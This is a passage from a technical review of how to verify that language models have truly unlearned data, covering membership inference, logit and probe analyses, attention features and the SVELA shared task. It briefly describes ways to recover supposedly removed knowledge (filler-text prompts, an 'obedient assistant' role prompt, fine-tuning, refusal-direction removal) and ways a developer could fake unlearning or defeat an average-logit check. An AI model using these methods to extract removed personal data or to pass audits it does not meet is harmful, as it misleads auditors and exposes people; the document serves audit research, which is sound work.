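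Membership inference uses output scores to guess whether a passage was in a model's training data. The simplest attack, LOSS, predicts that it was if the loss on the passage is low. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, typically the lowest 20%, on the assumption that an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few words the model gives very low probability, whereas a memorised one contains hardly any. To check unlearning, an evaluator compares the forget set with a holdout set of similar texts that the model never saw. If the attack cannot tell the two sets apart, the model scores the forget set like unseen text. Gradient ascent may raise the loss on the forget set far above the loss on the holdout set, which also distinguishes the two.

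### How well the scores separate models

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve such scores on versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, presented in various formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. For each score they computed the AUC, the chance that a random model trained on the facts scores higher than a random model trained without them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly.

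They then took roughly 400 unlearned models and, for each score, kept those that were still usable and counted as unlearned by that score. In the first test, they reduced the weights to 4-bit precision (quantization), which adds no knowledge to a model, and marked the score down if it rose. In the second, they retrained on the forget set and marked the score down if it recovered faster in the unlearned models than in a model trained only on the retain set.

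| Score | Main input | AUC | Quantization mark | Relearning mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Text | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE on paraphrases | Text | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Extraction strength | Greedy continuations | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Truth ratio | Token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

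Access to probabilities does not help much by itself. The plain answer probability separates the groups barely better than ROUGE, and the probability of a reworded answer does worse than either, at 0.71. The truth ratio does best of the probability measures, presumably because comparing a right answer with a similar wrong one cancels out the model's familiarity with the style of the answers. Extraction strength, which does best overall, measures how little of the answer a checker has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. Someone with only text access could compute it on any service that lets users write the beginning of a reply.

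Neither group of models behind the AUC column includes an unlearned model, so an AUC of 0.95 shows only that the truth ratio separates retained facts from never-seen ones, which is the easier task. The relearning column is closer to the real problem. A mark of 0.43 means, roughly, that the truth ratio rose more than twice as much in the unlearned models as in the retain-only model, even though they had passed as unlearned on that score. In a similar test with 150 unlearned models, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* reports nearly the same AUC for the truth ratio but a relearning mark of only 0.23.

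### A rival that never queries the model

A more basic problem with membership inference is that the training texts and the texts they are compared with may differ in ways unrelated to the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could reliably distinguish training texts from others on existing benchmarks. They conclude that auditors of unlearning cannot rely on state-of-the-art attacks.

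*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) repeated this on two benchmarks. WikiMIA takes its training texts from Wikipedia articles about events before a model's training cutoff and its other texts from articles about later events. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.97, because newer articles mention newer things. MIMIR avoids the time gap by drawing both sets from the official training and test portions of the Pile, a public text collection. The word-counting classifier still reached 0.646. In Maricato's tests on MIMIR with Pythia-2.8B, which trained on the Pile, the standard attacks LOSS and Min-K% reached 0.571 and 0.601, so both did worse than a classifier that never queried the model. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples, which LOSS and Min-K% don't use.

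Maricato mainly studied attacks that sample text and compare it with the real continuation. On MIMIR, adding the best of these to the word counts raised the AUC by 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero.

An AUC above 0.5 on a forget set is therefore weak evidence of residual knowledge until the evaluator has tried a blind classifier on the same texts. For TOFU, Dorna and colleagues reduced the differences between the forget and holdout texts by generating new invented authors with the same GPT-4 version and prompts. Comparing the scores with those of a retain-only model also helps, because differences between the texts affect that model's scores too. Dorna and colleagues warn that real cases often lack both a matching holdout set and a retain-only model.

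An average over many documents can also hide a serious leak in a few. Maricato took 500 Pile documents containing an email address or phone number, gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations for each. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model reproduced the exact address or number and did not produce it after an unrelated prefix. The check with an unrelated prefix excludes strings the model would write anywhere, and it doesn't require a retain-only model. Leakage was about three times as common in code as in prose. Pythia had not undergone unlearning, but the method can be applied directly to a forget set of personal details. For a single phone number, generated text can therefore give much stronger evidence than an aggregate score based on probabilities.

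### What the logits contain

In z = Wh, the last step before softmax, the matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the final hidden state h (32,000 by 4,096 in Llama-2-7B). If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, anyone who knows W and all the logits can calculate h exactly:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

A full set of logits then contains the same information as the final hidden state h. That single vector is generally not enough to reconstruct the earlier layers, so a fact that survives only in those layers may leave no trace in the logits.

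The formula also lets an outsider work out the size of the hidden state without knowing W. Every logit vector lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space, and the subspace's dimension can be calculated from enough outputs. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this method to estimate a hidden size of about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000. Another use they list is checking for certain kinds of model update. An update that changes W generally moves the subspace, but one that changes only earlier layers does not, so this check could detect some unlearning methods and would miss others.

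Some verifiers reduce the logits at each step to their average. With V tokens in the vocabulary and w_i as the row of W for token i, the average is

(1/V) Σ z_i = (1/V) Σ w_i · h = w̄ · h

where w̄ is the mean row of W. Of the 4,096 numbers in h, this keeps a single weighted sum. It is also a sum that has no effect on the text, because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show this.

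| Logits | Average | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 |
| (7, 4, 4) | 5 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The models in the first two rows behave identically but have different averages. The first and third have the same average, although one puts nearly all its probability on one answer and the other spreads it almost evenly. Entropy and the top-two gap would be equal for the first two models and different for the first and third.

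The average logit may still correlate with forgetting. It depends on h, so an unlearning method that shifts h will usually shift the average too, and a classifier trained on examples can learn the pattern. But nothing in the algebra implies that a forgotten fact should have a higher or lower average than one the model never saw. A developer could also subtract w̄ from every row of the output matrix, which would make the average zero for every question without changing any probability. The average is therefore a fragile basis for a verdict, even where it works.

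Someone who knows W can usually calculate the average logit from the probabilities. The probabilities determine the differences between logits, which are normally enough to determine h, and h determines the average.

A checker who sees only the highest logits gets part of h. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed three models computer-generated scenes, asked whether a particular object was present and trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these were the accuracies for whether the object was large or small, where guessing scores 50%:

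| Classifier's input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 2 logits | 56% |
| Top 20 logits for each query | 67% |
| About 70 logits | 81% |
| Best hidden layer | 89% |

When a model answers only "yes", the word doesn't give the object's size, but about 70 logits reveal it most of the time. However, the models had just seen the object, and none had undergone unlearning. The experiment therefore shows that logits can carry unrequested information that is active in the model at that moment, but not that they carry facts the model stores in its weights and fails to retrieve.

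### Text, logits and probes on the same models

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested directly whether logits reveal forgotten knowledge that text does not. They used WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions and models from eight unlearning methods, built on Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3. They compared three measurements:

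- The text score checks whether the model's next token is the correct letter. If the token isn't one of A to D, the question counts as a guess and gets 25%.
- The logit score takes whichever of the four letters has the highest logit, whatever the model writes.
- The probe score comes from a small classifier that tries to read the answer from the hidden states at each layer.

They also varied the prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku turned questions into poems or conversations, removed the jargon or translated them. Other variations added meaningless filler in English, Latin or Hindi before the question.

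Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning. The next table covers two unlearned versions, one treated with RMU and the other with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). The text scores are calculated from the accuracies and answer rates that Jang and colleagues report.

| Method and prompt | Text score | Logit score |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, original questions | 30.1% | 30.2% |
| RMU, Latin filler | 32.4% | 33.4% |
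| ELM, jargon removed | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| ELM, Latin filler | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| ELM, Hindi filler | 57.6% | 57.1% |

The two scores never differ by more than about one point. The RMU result is the most informative because that model answered only 37% of the original questions with a letter. If it still had the answers but produced gibberish instead, the logits for the four letters should have favored the correct one on the other 63%. On those questions, the letter with the highest logit was correct 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. The letters the RMU model did give were right 39% of the time, so some knowledge was still available, but the text alone already showed that.

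Changing the prompt affected scores far more than changing the level of access. Adding a block of irrelevant Hindi text raised ELM's score by 27 points, from about 30% on the original questions. The same filler brought ELM versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to 47% and 59%. The other methods showed no comparable gain, though several of them, including gradient difference, had also damaged the models' general abilities. The probes likewise found nothing meaningful in the RMU model but reached high accuracy on ELM with the Hindi filler.

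Jang and colleagues conclude that logits are "not meaningfully more informative" than output tokens. Their evidence supports this well for multiple-choice questions, but their test uses only the order of four logits. If the correct letter ranks a close second, it counts as a miss, although a truth ratio would register it. They also had no retain-only model for comparison.

Agreement among the three measurements does not show that RMU removed the knowledge either. The retraining experiment that Feng and colleagues cite suggests that text, logits and these probes can all miss knowledge that a little training brings back.

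### What commercial services return

Anyone can compute every score above on a model with published weights. Commercial services return much less, and some have recently cut back. In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they worked for a time on previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro and then stopped. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, and was told that the service was working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

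OpenAI's recent models return log-probabilities only in some settings. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting log-probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed with a server error. In the post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user turned reasoning off because the service does not support log-probabilities for reasoning output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from low to max but no "none" setting, which suggests that this model doesn't return log-probabilities at all.

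A checker can't compute most of these scores, even with a service that returns the top 20 log-probabilities. Such a service gives probabilities only for the tokens that the model writes and a few alternatives, but the truth ratio, loss and Min-K% require probabilities for an answer that the checker supplies. If the right answer isn't among the alternatives, the checker learns only that its probability is below the lowest one listed. The checker can't compute the average logit either.

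## What do verifiers read in hidden states and attention?

A checker who has a model's weights can record every hidden state and attention weight the model computes while processing a forget-set question. None of these numbers is labeled "genre" or "birthplace", so the checker needs a way to turn them into evidence about a particular fact.

### Trained probes

A probe is a small model that someone trains to predict a piece of information from another model's hidden states. To find out whether an unlearned model still holds the genres of TOFU's forgotten authors, a checker could do the following:

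1. Feed the model questions about the authors and save the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
2. Label each saved vector with the author's real genre.
3. Train a classifier on some of the vectors, without changing the unlearned model itself.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining vectors, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

The simplest probe is a linear probe, which scores each possible answer k with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant, w_k · h + b_k. It can find information that lies along a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the model may store it in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

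In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of unlearned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. After every major unlearning method tested, on both TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still predict whether a question came from the forget set.

That result concerns membership in the forget set. The 2026 *Do LLMs Really Forget?* instead tests whether hidden states contain the facts themselves, using probes that generate answers. Each layer's probe starts as a copy of the model's output matrix and is then trained to produce forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states. Training uses 80% of the questions, and the other 20% are kept for testing.

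One MUSE-News question asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the correct answer is 2005. A Llama-2-7B model treated with NPO answered "2004", but the probe on layer 28 produced "2005". Models treated with two other unlearning methods answered "2001" and "2000", and the probe again produced "2005".

Other tests showed the same pattern. On a 100-point scale of how closely a model reproduces the news articles, the original scored 56.3 and the NPO model 0.3, yet probes recovered significant amounts of the text from several layers of the unlearned models. On WMDP's biology questions, models treated with gradient difference and NPO revealed almost nothing in their free-form answers, but the probes again recovered a good deal. RMU did worst in this test, although it had looked best on WMDP's multiple-choice questions and earlier linear probes had found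 little in models treated with it. A linear probe's failure to find knowledge is therefore weak evidence that RMU removed it.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also contains a proof that information can be present in the final hidden state and absent from the output. It uses the fact that softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. Suppose there is a direction v for which Wv is nearly the same number in every entry, with ε as the largest deviation. Moving the hidden state along v then barely changes the probabilities. If the model encodes a sensitive fact S as a position along v, with μ_S as the average position for each value of S, the proof gives two bounds:

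- The output contains at most ε² Var(μ_S) of information about S.
- The hidden state contains at least ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²), where N measures how spread out the positions are and τ² is the variance of the noise along v.

The second bound doesn't involve ε. If ε is zero, the output gives away nothing about S, however much the hidden state contains.

This shows only what is possible and doesn't establish what unlearning methods do. If W has full column rank, at most one direction can have ε = 0, and moving along it changes the average logit, so someone with the raw logits could detect the change. It is more realistic for information to be hidden along directions with a small but nonzero ε. The probe results matter more here than the theorem because they come from trained models, and the probes found much of the information in middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

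### What a probe can learn by itself

The main objection to probing is that the answer may come from the probe rather than the model. On Llama-2-7B, a probe the size of the output matrix has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, adjustable weights. MUSE-News has 100 forget-set questions, and the probe trains on 80 of them. With that many weights, it could memorise all 80 answers, and we could then learn nothing about the model from the probe's accuracy on those questions.

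Testing a probe on held-out facts guards against simple memorisation, but not against overlap between facts. In TOFU, an answer about Carmen Montenegro's best-known book may mention that she writes historical fiction. If that answer is in the probe's training data and the question about her genre is in the test, the probe can get the genre right just by recognising her name in the hidden state, and a model would represent her name even if it had never learned anything about her.

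A stricter test puts all the data about each person in either the training set or the test set, so the probe is tested only on new people. In *MALTO at SVELA*, Munis, Sabato and colleagues tried both kinds of split while developing a classifier that uses internal measurements to label questions as retained, forgotten or never seen. Their neural-network classifier's score fell steeply when no person appeared in both sets. Much of its earlier success had presumably come from recognising people from the training set.

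Even with a clean split, a probe can do better than chance by exploiting patterns, such as a link between an author's birthplace and genre. The best control is to train the same probe in the same way on a retain-only model. That score shows how well the probe can do when the model never learned the facts, so only the amount by which the unlearned model's score exceeds it is evidence of residual knowledge.

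An experiment on image classifiers shows how large that baseline can be. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) made a network forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then replaced the network's final layer with a new one and trained only that layer, on 2% of the original data. When they did the same with a retain-only network, the new layer reached up to 41% accuracy on the class that the network had never seen. Guessing would give about 10%, so without this control, 41% would have looked like clear evidence of residual knowledge. With some of the unlearned networks, the new layer exceeded 82%, and the evidence of residual knowledge is the difference between that figure and 41%.

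*Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports no retain-only control for its probes. This matters most on TOFU, where the leak@k experiments found that a retain-only model of the same size answers about 17% of the questions correctly in a single reply. A year such as 2005 can also be guessed, though luck is less likely when all three probes produce it. The verbatim news text is the strongest evidence, because an article can continue in so many ways, but it also lacks a retain-only score.

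Without a retain-only model, a checker can invent people, write questions about them that match those about the forgotten people as closely as possible, and train a probe on these questions as well. If the probe does equally well on the invented people, its success on the forgotten people is only weak evidence that the model retains information about them.

### Putting a number on what remains

Probe accuracy shows that information can be read from the hidden states, but not how much the unlearning removed. Goel and colleagues try to measure both. They start from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half the questions come from the forget set, learning whether a given question does gives one bit of information. Hidden states that always show whether a question comes from the forget set contain that one bit, and hidden states that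 never help contain zero.

They then compare the original model's hidden states with the unlearned model's. "Unlearned knowledge" is the information about forget-set membership that only the original's hidden states contain, and "residual knowledge" is the information that both contain. To estimate residual knowledge, they train one linear probe on each model and penalise the pair for disagreeing. They count whatever the two probes can predict while agreeing as residual knowledge.

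These are their results for Llama on TOFU, in bits, with the sum of the two quantities added:

| Model | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retain-only | – | 0.002 | – |

The last row is the control missing above, and it is close to zero, as it should be. Residual knowledge also correlates with how easily an attacker can recover the forgotten material. Goel and colleagues used two attacks, one that fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples and one that removes the direction in its hidden states associated with refusing. Across three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of the fine-tuning attack and 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of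 the direction-removal attack. For Min-K%++, a membership score based on output probabilities, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for direction removal.

The figures in bits are less trustworthy than the ranking. By definition, the unlearned and residual parts add up to all the information in the original model's hidden states. Every unlearned model in the table started from the same original, so the sum should be the same in each row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89.

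It is also unclear what the probes detect. In one printed example, the probes must distinguish a forgotten author from a retained one. The original model was trained on both authors in the same way, so familiarity can't separate them. Their names could, but names should be just as readable in a retain-only model, where the residual figure is nearly zero. The label is only "in the forget set or not", so even a high residual figure doesn't show that the model still encodes an author's birthplace or genre.

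RMU has the lowest residual knowledge in the table, but it leaked the most under the text-writing probes on WMDP. The two results come from different datasets and models, and also from different kinds of probe. A linear probe sets only a lower limit on the knowledge that remains, so a low value is not enough to pass a model. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is only a lower one, but argue that it is still useful to an auditor because a high value is enough to fail a model.

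Their decomposition uses only the final hidden layer, which anyone who knows the output matrix can normally calculate from a full set of logits, without direct access to the hidden states.

The Information Difference Index, which Jeon and colleagues developed for image classifiers, looks at several layers. For each layer ℓ they estimate I(Z_ℓ; Y), the mutual information between the layer's values Z_ℓ and a label Y that marks whether an image belongs to the forget set. The index compares the unlearned network (u), the retain-only network (r) and the original (o):

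IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^o; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)]

An index of 0 means the unlearned network's layers contain as much information about the forget set as the retain-only network's, and an index of 1 means they contain as much as the original's. A negative index means unlearning removed more information than retraining would have. The formula subtracts the retain-only network's value at each layer, so the index already includes that network as a control.

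Jeon and colleagues built a fake unlearning method to show why the index is needed. They trained only the last layer of an image classifier to copy the original's outputs with the forgotten class blocked, which took about six seconds. Of the six methods they compared, the fake one came closest to the retain-only network on a standard membership test, and it never recognised the forgotten class. Its index was exactly 1, because every layer below the last was unchanged. SalUn, a published method that also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero, scored 0.94, while gradient ascent scored 0.33.

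These figures do not apply to language models, which have no separate last layer that classifies people. A developer could still try the same trick on a language model's last few layers.

### The logit lens and rotated representations

The logit lens avoids the problem of probes that learn the answer, because it involves no training. The checker takes a hidden state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the model's own output matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

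p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

In practice, the model's final normalisation step comes first. If "historical" gets a high probability at layer 20 when the model processes the question about Montenegro, that layer contains the fact in a form the model's output stage can decode. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* reports that Patil, Hase and Bansal used the logit lens in 2024 to show that supposedly erased knowledge could still be decoded from middle layers.

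The weakness of the lens is that W fits the last layer. Earlier layers may encode the same information along other directions, and unlearning can move it to new ones. In a toy model with two-number hidden states and two genres, W gives historical fiction a logit of four times the first number and romance a logit of four times the second. In this example, unlearning rotates every hidden state at some layer by 90 degrees.

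| Author | Hidden state | Logits (historical, romance) | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro, before | (1, 0) | 4, 0 | Historical fiction, 98% |
| A romance author, before | (0, 1) | 0, 4 | Romance, 98% |
| Montenegro, after | (0, 1) | 0, 4 | Romance, 98% |
| A romance author, after | (−1, 0) | −4, 0 | Romance, 98% |

The rotation leaves the two hidden states as far apart as they were before, but the lens now gives "romance" for both authors, so a checker might wrongly conclude that Montenegro's genre is gone. A probe trained on the rotated states would separate them perfectly, and an attacker could undo the rotation with a single matrix. A probe trained on the original model and reused on the unlearned one would fail as the lens does, because any decoder that stays fixed while the representation moves can make a change of coordinates look like removal.

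A fixed decoder can't invent an answer from its own training data, but it can miss information that has moved. A freshly trained probe can find the moved information, but it needs the controls described above because it can also learn the answer from its training data. Using both is sensible. If the fixed decoder finds nothing and a well-controlled probe finds the fact, unlearning has probably moved the fact rather than removed it.

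In practice, the lens does better than the toy model might suggest. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* tests a version that compares the unlearned model with a retain-only one at every layer. Its score separated versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained on TOFU's forget set from versions trained without it, with an AUC of 0.927. Its overall score, which also counts stability under quantization and relearning, was 0.902, compared with 0.875 for extraction strength, the best output-based score. Reading the middle layers therefore brought a small improvement. The paper also includes cases where shifted representations made measures of this kind give misleading results.

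### Similarity between whole models

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two models without looking for any particular fact. The checker feeds the same n questions to both and collects one hidden state per question from a given layer. This gives two tables of numbers, X and Y, with one row per question. After subtracting each column's mean, the checker computes

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

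where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the questions in the same way, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Rotating all the hidden states together leaves their positions relative to one another unchanged, so CKA between the "before" and "after" states in the toy model is exactly 1. CKA is therefore useful for spotting a rotation that would make the logit lens's results misleading.

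CKA is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten something. Most of the variation in hidden states comes from differences in the length, wording and topic of the questions about authors, and very little comes from the genre of any one invented writer. Two models can therefore have very high CKA even if only one of them knows that writer's genre. Gradient ascent can also lower CKA by damaging the model generally, without removing any fact.

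CKA accordingly did badly on Llama-3.2-1B, with an overall score of 0.051, the lowest of the 20 measures. Comparing each model with the retain-only one, it separated models with and without the forget-set knowledge with an AUC of only 0.648. Its score for stability under quantization was nearly perfect, at 0.997, but its relearning score was 0.013, meaning that it responded to relearning quite differently in the unlearned models than in the retain-only model.

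### Attention patterns and changes between layers

Let a_{t,s} be the attention weight that position t gives to position s, averaged over a layer's attention heads. Munis and colleagues summarise a layer with two main quantities, each averaged over the n positions in the text:

- Entropy, (1/n) Σ_t (−Σ_s a_{t,s} log₂ a_{t,s}), is high when positions spread their attention widely.
- Concentration, (1/n) Σ_t max_s a_{t,s}, is the average of the largest weight at each position.

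A position that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits and a concentration of 0.25. If it gives one token 97% and each of the others 1%, the entropy is about 0.24 bits and the concentration is 0.97. The two measures usually move in opposite directions, but they are not interchangeable. Weights of (½, ½, 0, 0) and (½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙) both have a concentration of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and about 1.8 bits.

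Verifiers use attention features because a model may attend more sharply when it processes familiar text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists lower attention entropy as the expected sign that a text was in the training data, though for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *AttenMIA* (2026) reports that attention features identify training texts considerably better than measures based on output confidence. Neither result is about unlearning. A forgotten text was also in the training data, and there is no clear reason to expect the model's attention on it to be either sharper or more diffuse than on a text it never saw.

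Attention measures also have mechanical weaknesses. The maximum possible entropy grows with the length of the text, so a model can seem less familiar with a question just because the question is longer. Averaging over heads can hide sharp patterns. If two heads each attend to a single but different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged attention has an entropy of 1 bit. Attention weights also show where information comes from but not what it is, so the same pattern could bring in "historical fiction" from one model's hidden states and "romance" from another's.

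The alternative is to measure how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Munis and colleagues use the distance ‖h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ‖ and the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. These measures reflect everything a layer does, including the small network after attention, where the model may retrieve a fact, but they don't identify the fact either.

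Munis and colleagues compared the measures by training classifiers on each group of measures separately. After a model had unlearned either everything about some invented people or only single facts about them, the classifiers labelled questions as retained, forgotten or never seen. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and weights the three labels equally. The figures below are averages over the five unlearning methods they tested.

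| What the model unlearned | Attention by layer | Selected heads | Change between layers | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole people, 1B model | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Whole people, 3B model | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Single facts, 1B model | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Single facts, 3B model | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Change between layers scored clearly higher than layer-level attention when the model had unlearned whole people. For single facts, the order depended on the size of the model. Most of these scores, however, are no better than the roughly 0.33 expected from assigning labels at random in proportion to how common they are. The classifiers' test data also held only about 90 questions, of which perhaps 14 were forgotten, so a few lucky guesses could reorder most rows. Only the score of 0.43 stands out. Removing whole people probably disturbs the hidden states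 enough to detect, but these results give little reason to think a checker could find one forgotten phone number from attention entropy.

### Readable and usable information

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that information can be read from a hidden state, not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore a fact the hidden state contains, as they may ignore the number of commas in the question.

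Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, separated the two in image classifiers. Their networks had learned shortcuts. In one dataset, most of the small dogs were indoors and most of the big dogs outdoors, so a network could use the background to guess the size. Several methods tried to remove this habit, some of them adapted from unlearning. The test has four steps:

1. Within each class, find the direction in the network's last hidden layer that separates indoor from outdoor pictures, after taking out part of what separates small dogs from big ones.
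2. Discard the direction if the two groups barely differ along it or have too few examples.
3. For each test picture, triple the part of the hidden state that lies along this direction.
4. Pass the result to the network's original final layer and see whether the old mistakes return.

A linear probe identified the background within each class with nearly the same accuracy for the ordinary network (95.1%) and after the removal methods (95.2% on average). The restoration test gave very different results. The next table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of dog and background.

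| Network | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on balanced data | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| GroupDRO, which trains for the worst group | 85.6% | 74.8% |
| Adapted SCRUB, an unlearning method | 55.8% | 10.0% |

Information about the background was still readable from the hidden states after both GroupDRO and adapted SCRUB. Amplifying it brought the shortcut back after SCRUB, but the final layer was much less affected after GroupDRO, which suggests that the GroupDRO network still encoded the background but had largely stopped relying on it. Using shuffled or random directions instead lowered accuracy by little more than a point on average, so the damage did not come from disturbing the hidden states in general.

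The size of the effect depends heavily, though, on a setting that controls how much of the difference between the two classes step 1 removes. In a dataset of faces, the average drop was 38.7 points when step 1 removed none of the difference and 1.9 points when it removed all of it. Lu and Ji chose a value halfway between. They also point out that a network that passes may still fail under a different kind of restoration.

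Which property matters, readability or use, depends on who might look for the information. If the later layers don't use a fact, someone who can only chat with the model can't get it, but someone who downloads the weights can train a probe to read it. A private phone number in an openly published model is therefore exposed if a probe can read it. A developer who wants to know whether the model might start using the fact again needs to test whether the model uses what its hidden states contain. The most direct such test for language models is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run or model into another.

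*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rougher method. The audit makes several noisy versions of a question by adding random noise to the tokens that name the forgotten subject, such as "Harry Potter". It then takes the difference between the hidden states for the clean question and the average for the noisy ones, and feeds it back into the model while the model writes an answer. If the model now answers correctly, it presumably had the information in a usable form.

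The results were mixed. For a Llama-3-8B that had unlearned 30 real people by gradient ascent, the average overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.27 to 0.54, more than with any of the prompt-based audits. On Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model it rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but telling the model to play an absolutely obedient assistant raised it to 0.78. The tests were small, with 35 questions about Harry Potter and 16 for the smallest TOFU forget set. The overlap score is also doubtful. After NPO, the Llama model scored 0.87 without the audit and 0.94 with it, while the original model scored 0.79 before any unlearning. An unlearned model can't have recovered more than the original knew, so at least part of these gains must come from how the answers were worded.

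## What happened when both kinds of verifier were tried on the same models?

Most published tests of verifiers use different models, facts and scores, so it is hard to tell whether a better result comes from the verifier or from the setting. The SVELA shared task gave competing verifiers the same unlearned models and questions. It was part of EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. According to the timetable on the SVELA website, teams had from late September to early December 2025 to build their systems. Eight teams registered, and four published descriptions of their systems.

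### The people, the models and the labels

For *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 biographies of fictional actors and film directors, using facts they had drawn from lists and random number generators. Each biography contains 20 facts: five about background, seven about career, three about achievements and five about private life, including an address, a phone number and an email address. Each fact has one question. One invented director, Lucrezia Bartoli, was born in Florence and collects stamps.

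The same researchers then organised SVELA with 800 of these people, 200 each in Italian, Spanish, French and German. They fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and applied five unlearning methods. *TOFU* also used four of them: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and "I don't know" training. The fifth, plain fine-tuning, trains the model for one more pass on the retain set alone and relies on the model gradually losing what it learned from the forget set.

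A verifier in SVELA has to assign one of three labels:

- "Retain" means the model learned the information and nobody tried to remove it.
- "Forget" means the model learned the information and an unlearning method then targeted it.
- "Never-used" means the information was never in the training data.

In the first task, everything about a person has the same label. In the second, each fact has its own label, so for one model, Bartoli's awards might be labelled as kept, her phone number as forgotten and her birthplace as never seen. The organisers ran the teams' submitted code on models whose unlearning method they had not disclosed.

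For each task, teams received 912 labelled questions: 576 retain, 144 forget and 192 never-used. The test contained 4,416 more. Munis and colleagues note that none of the people in the test appeared in the training questions, so a verifier gained nothing from memorising names.

Teams also worked without the answers. *Ita-Lib at SVELA* (Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero, 2026) says that a labelled row contained an identity number, a name, a language, a topic and a question. Teams therefore could not compute the truth ratio or any other score that starts from a known answer. A real checker would often have more to work with, since a person who asks a company to delete a phone number knows the number.

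### The baseline and the four systems

The baseline and all four systems turn the model's processing of a question into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier on the labelled rows to predict the label.

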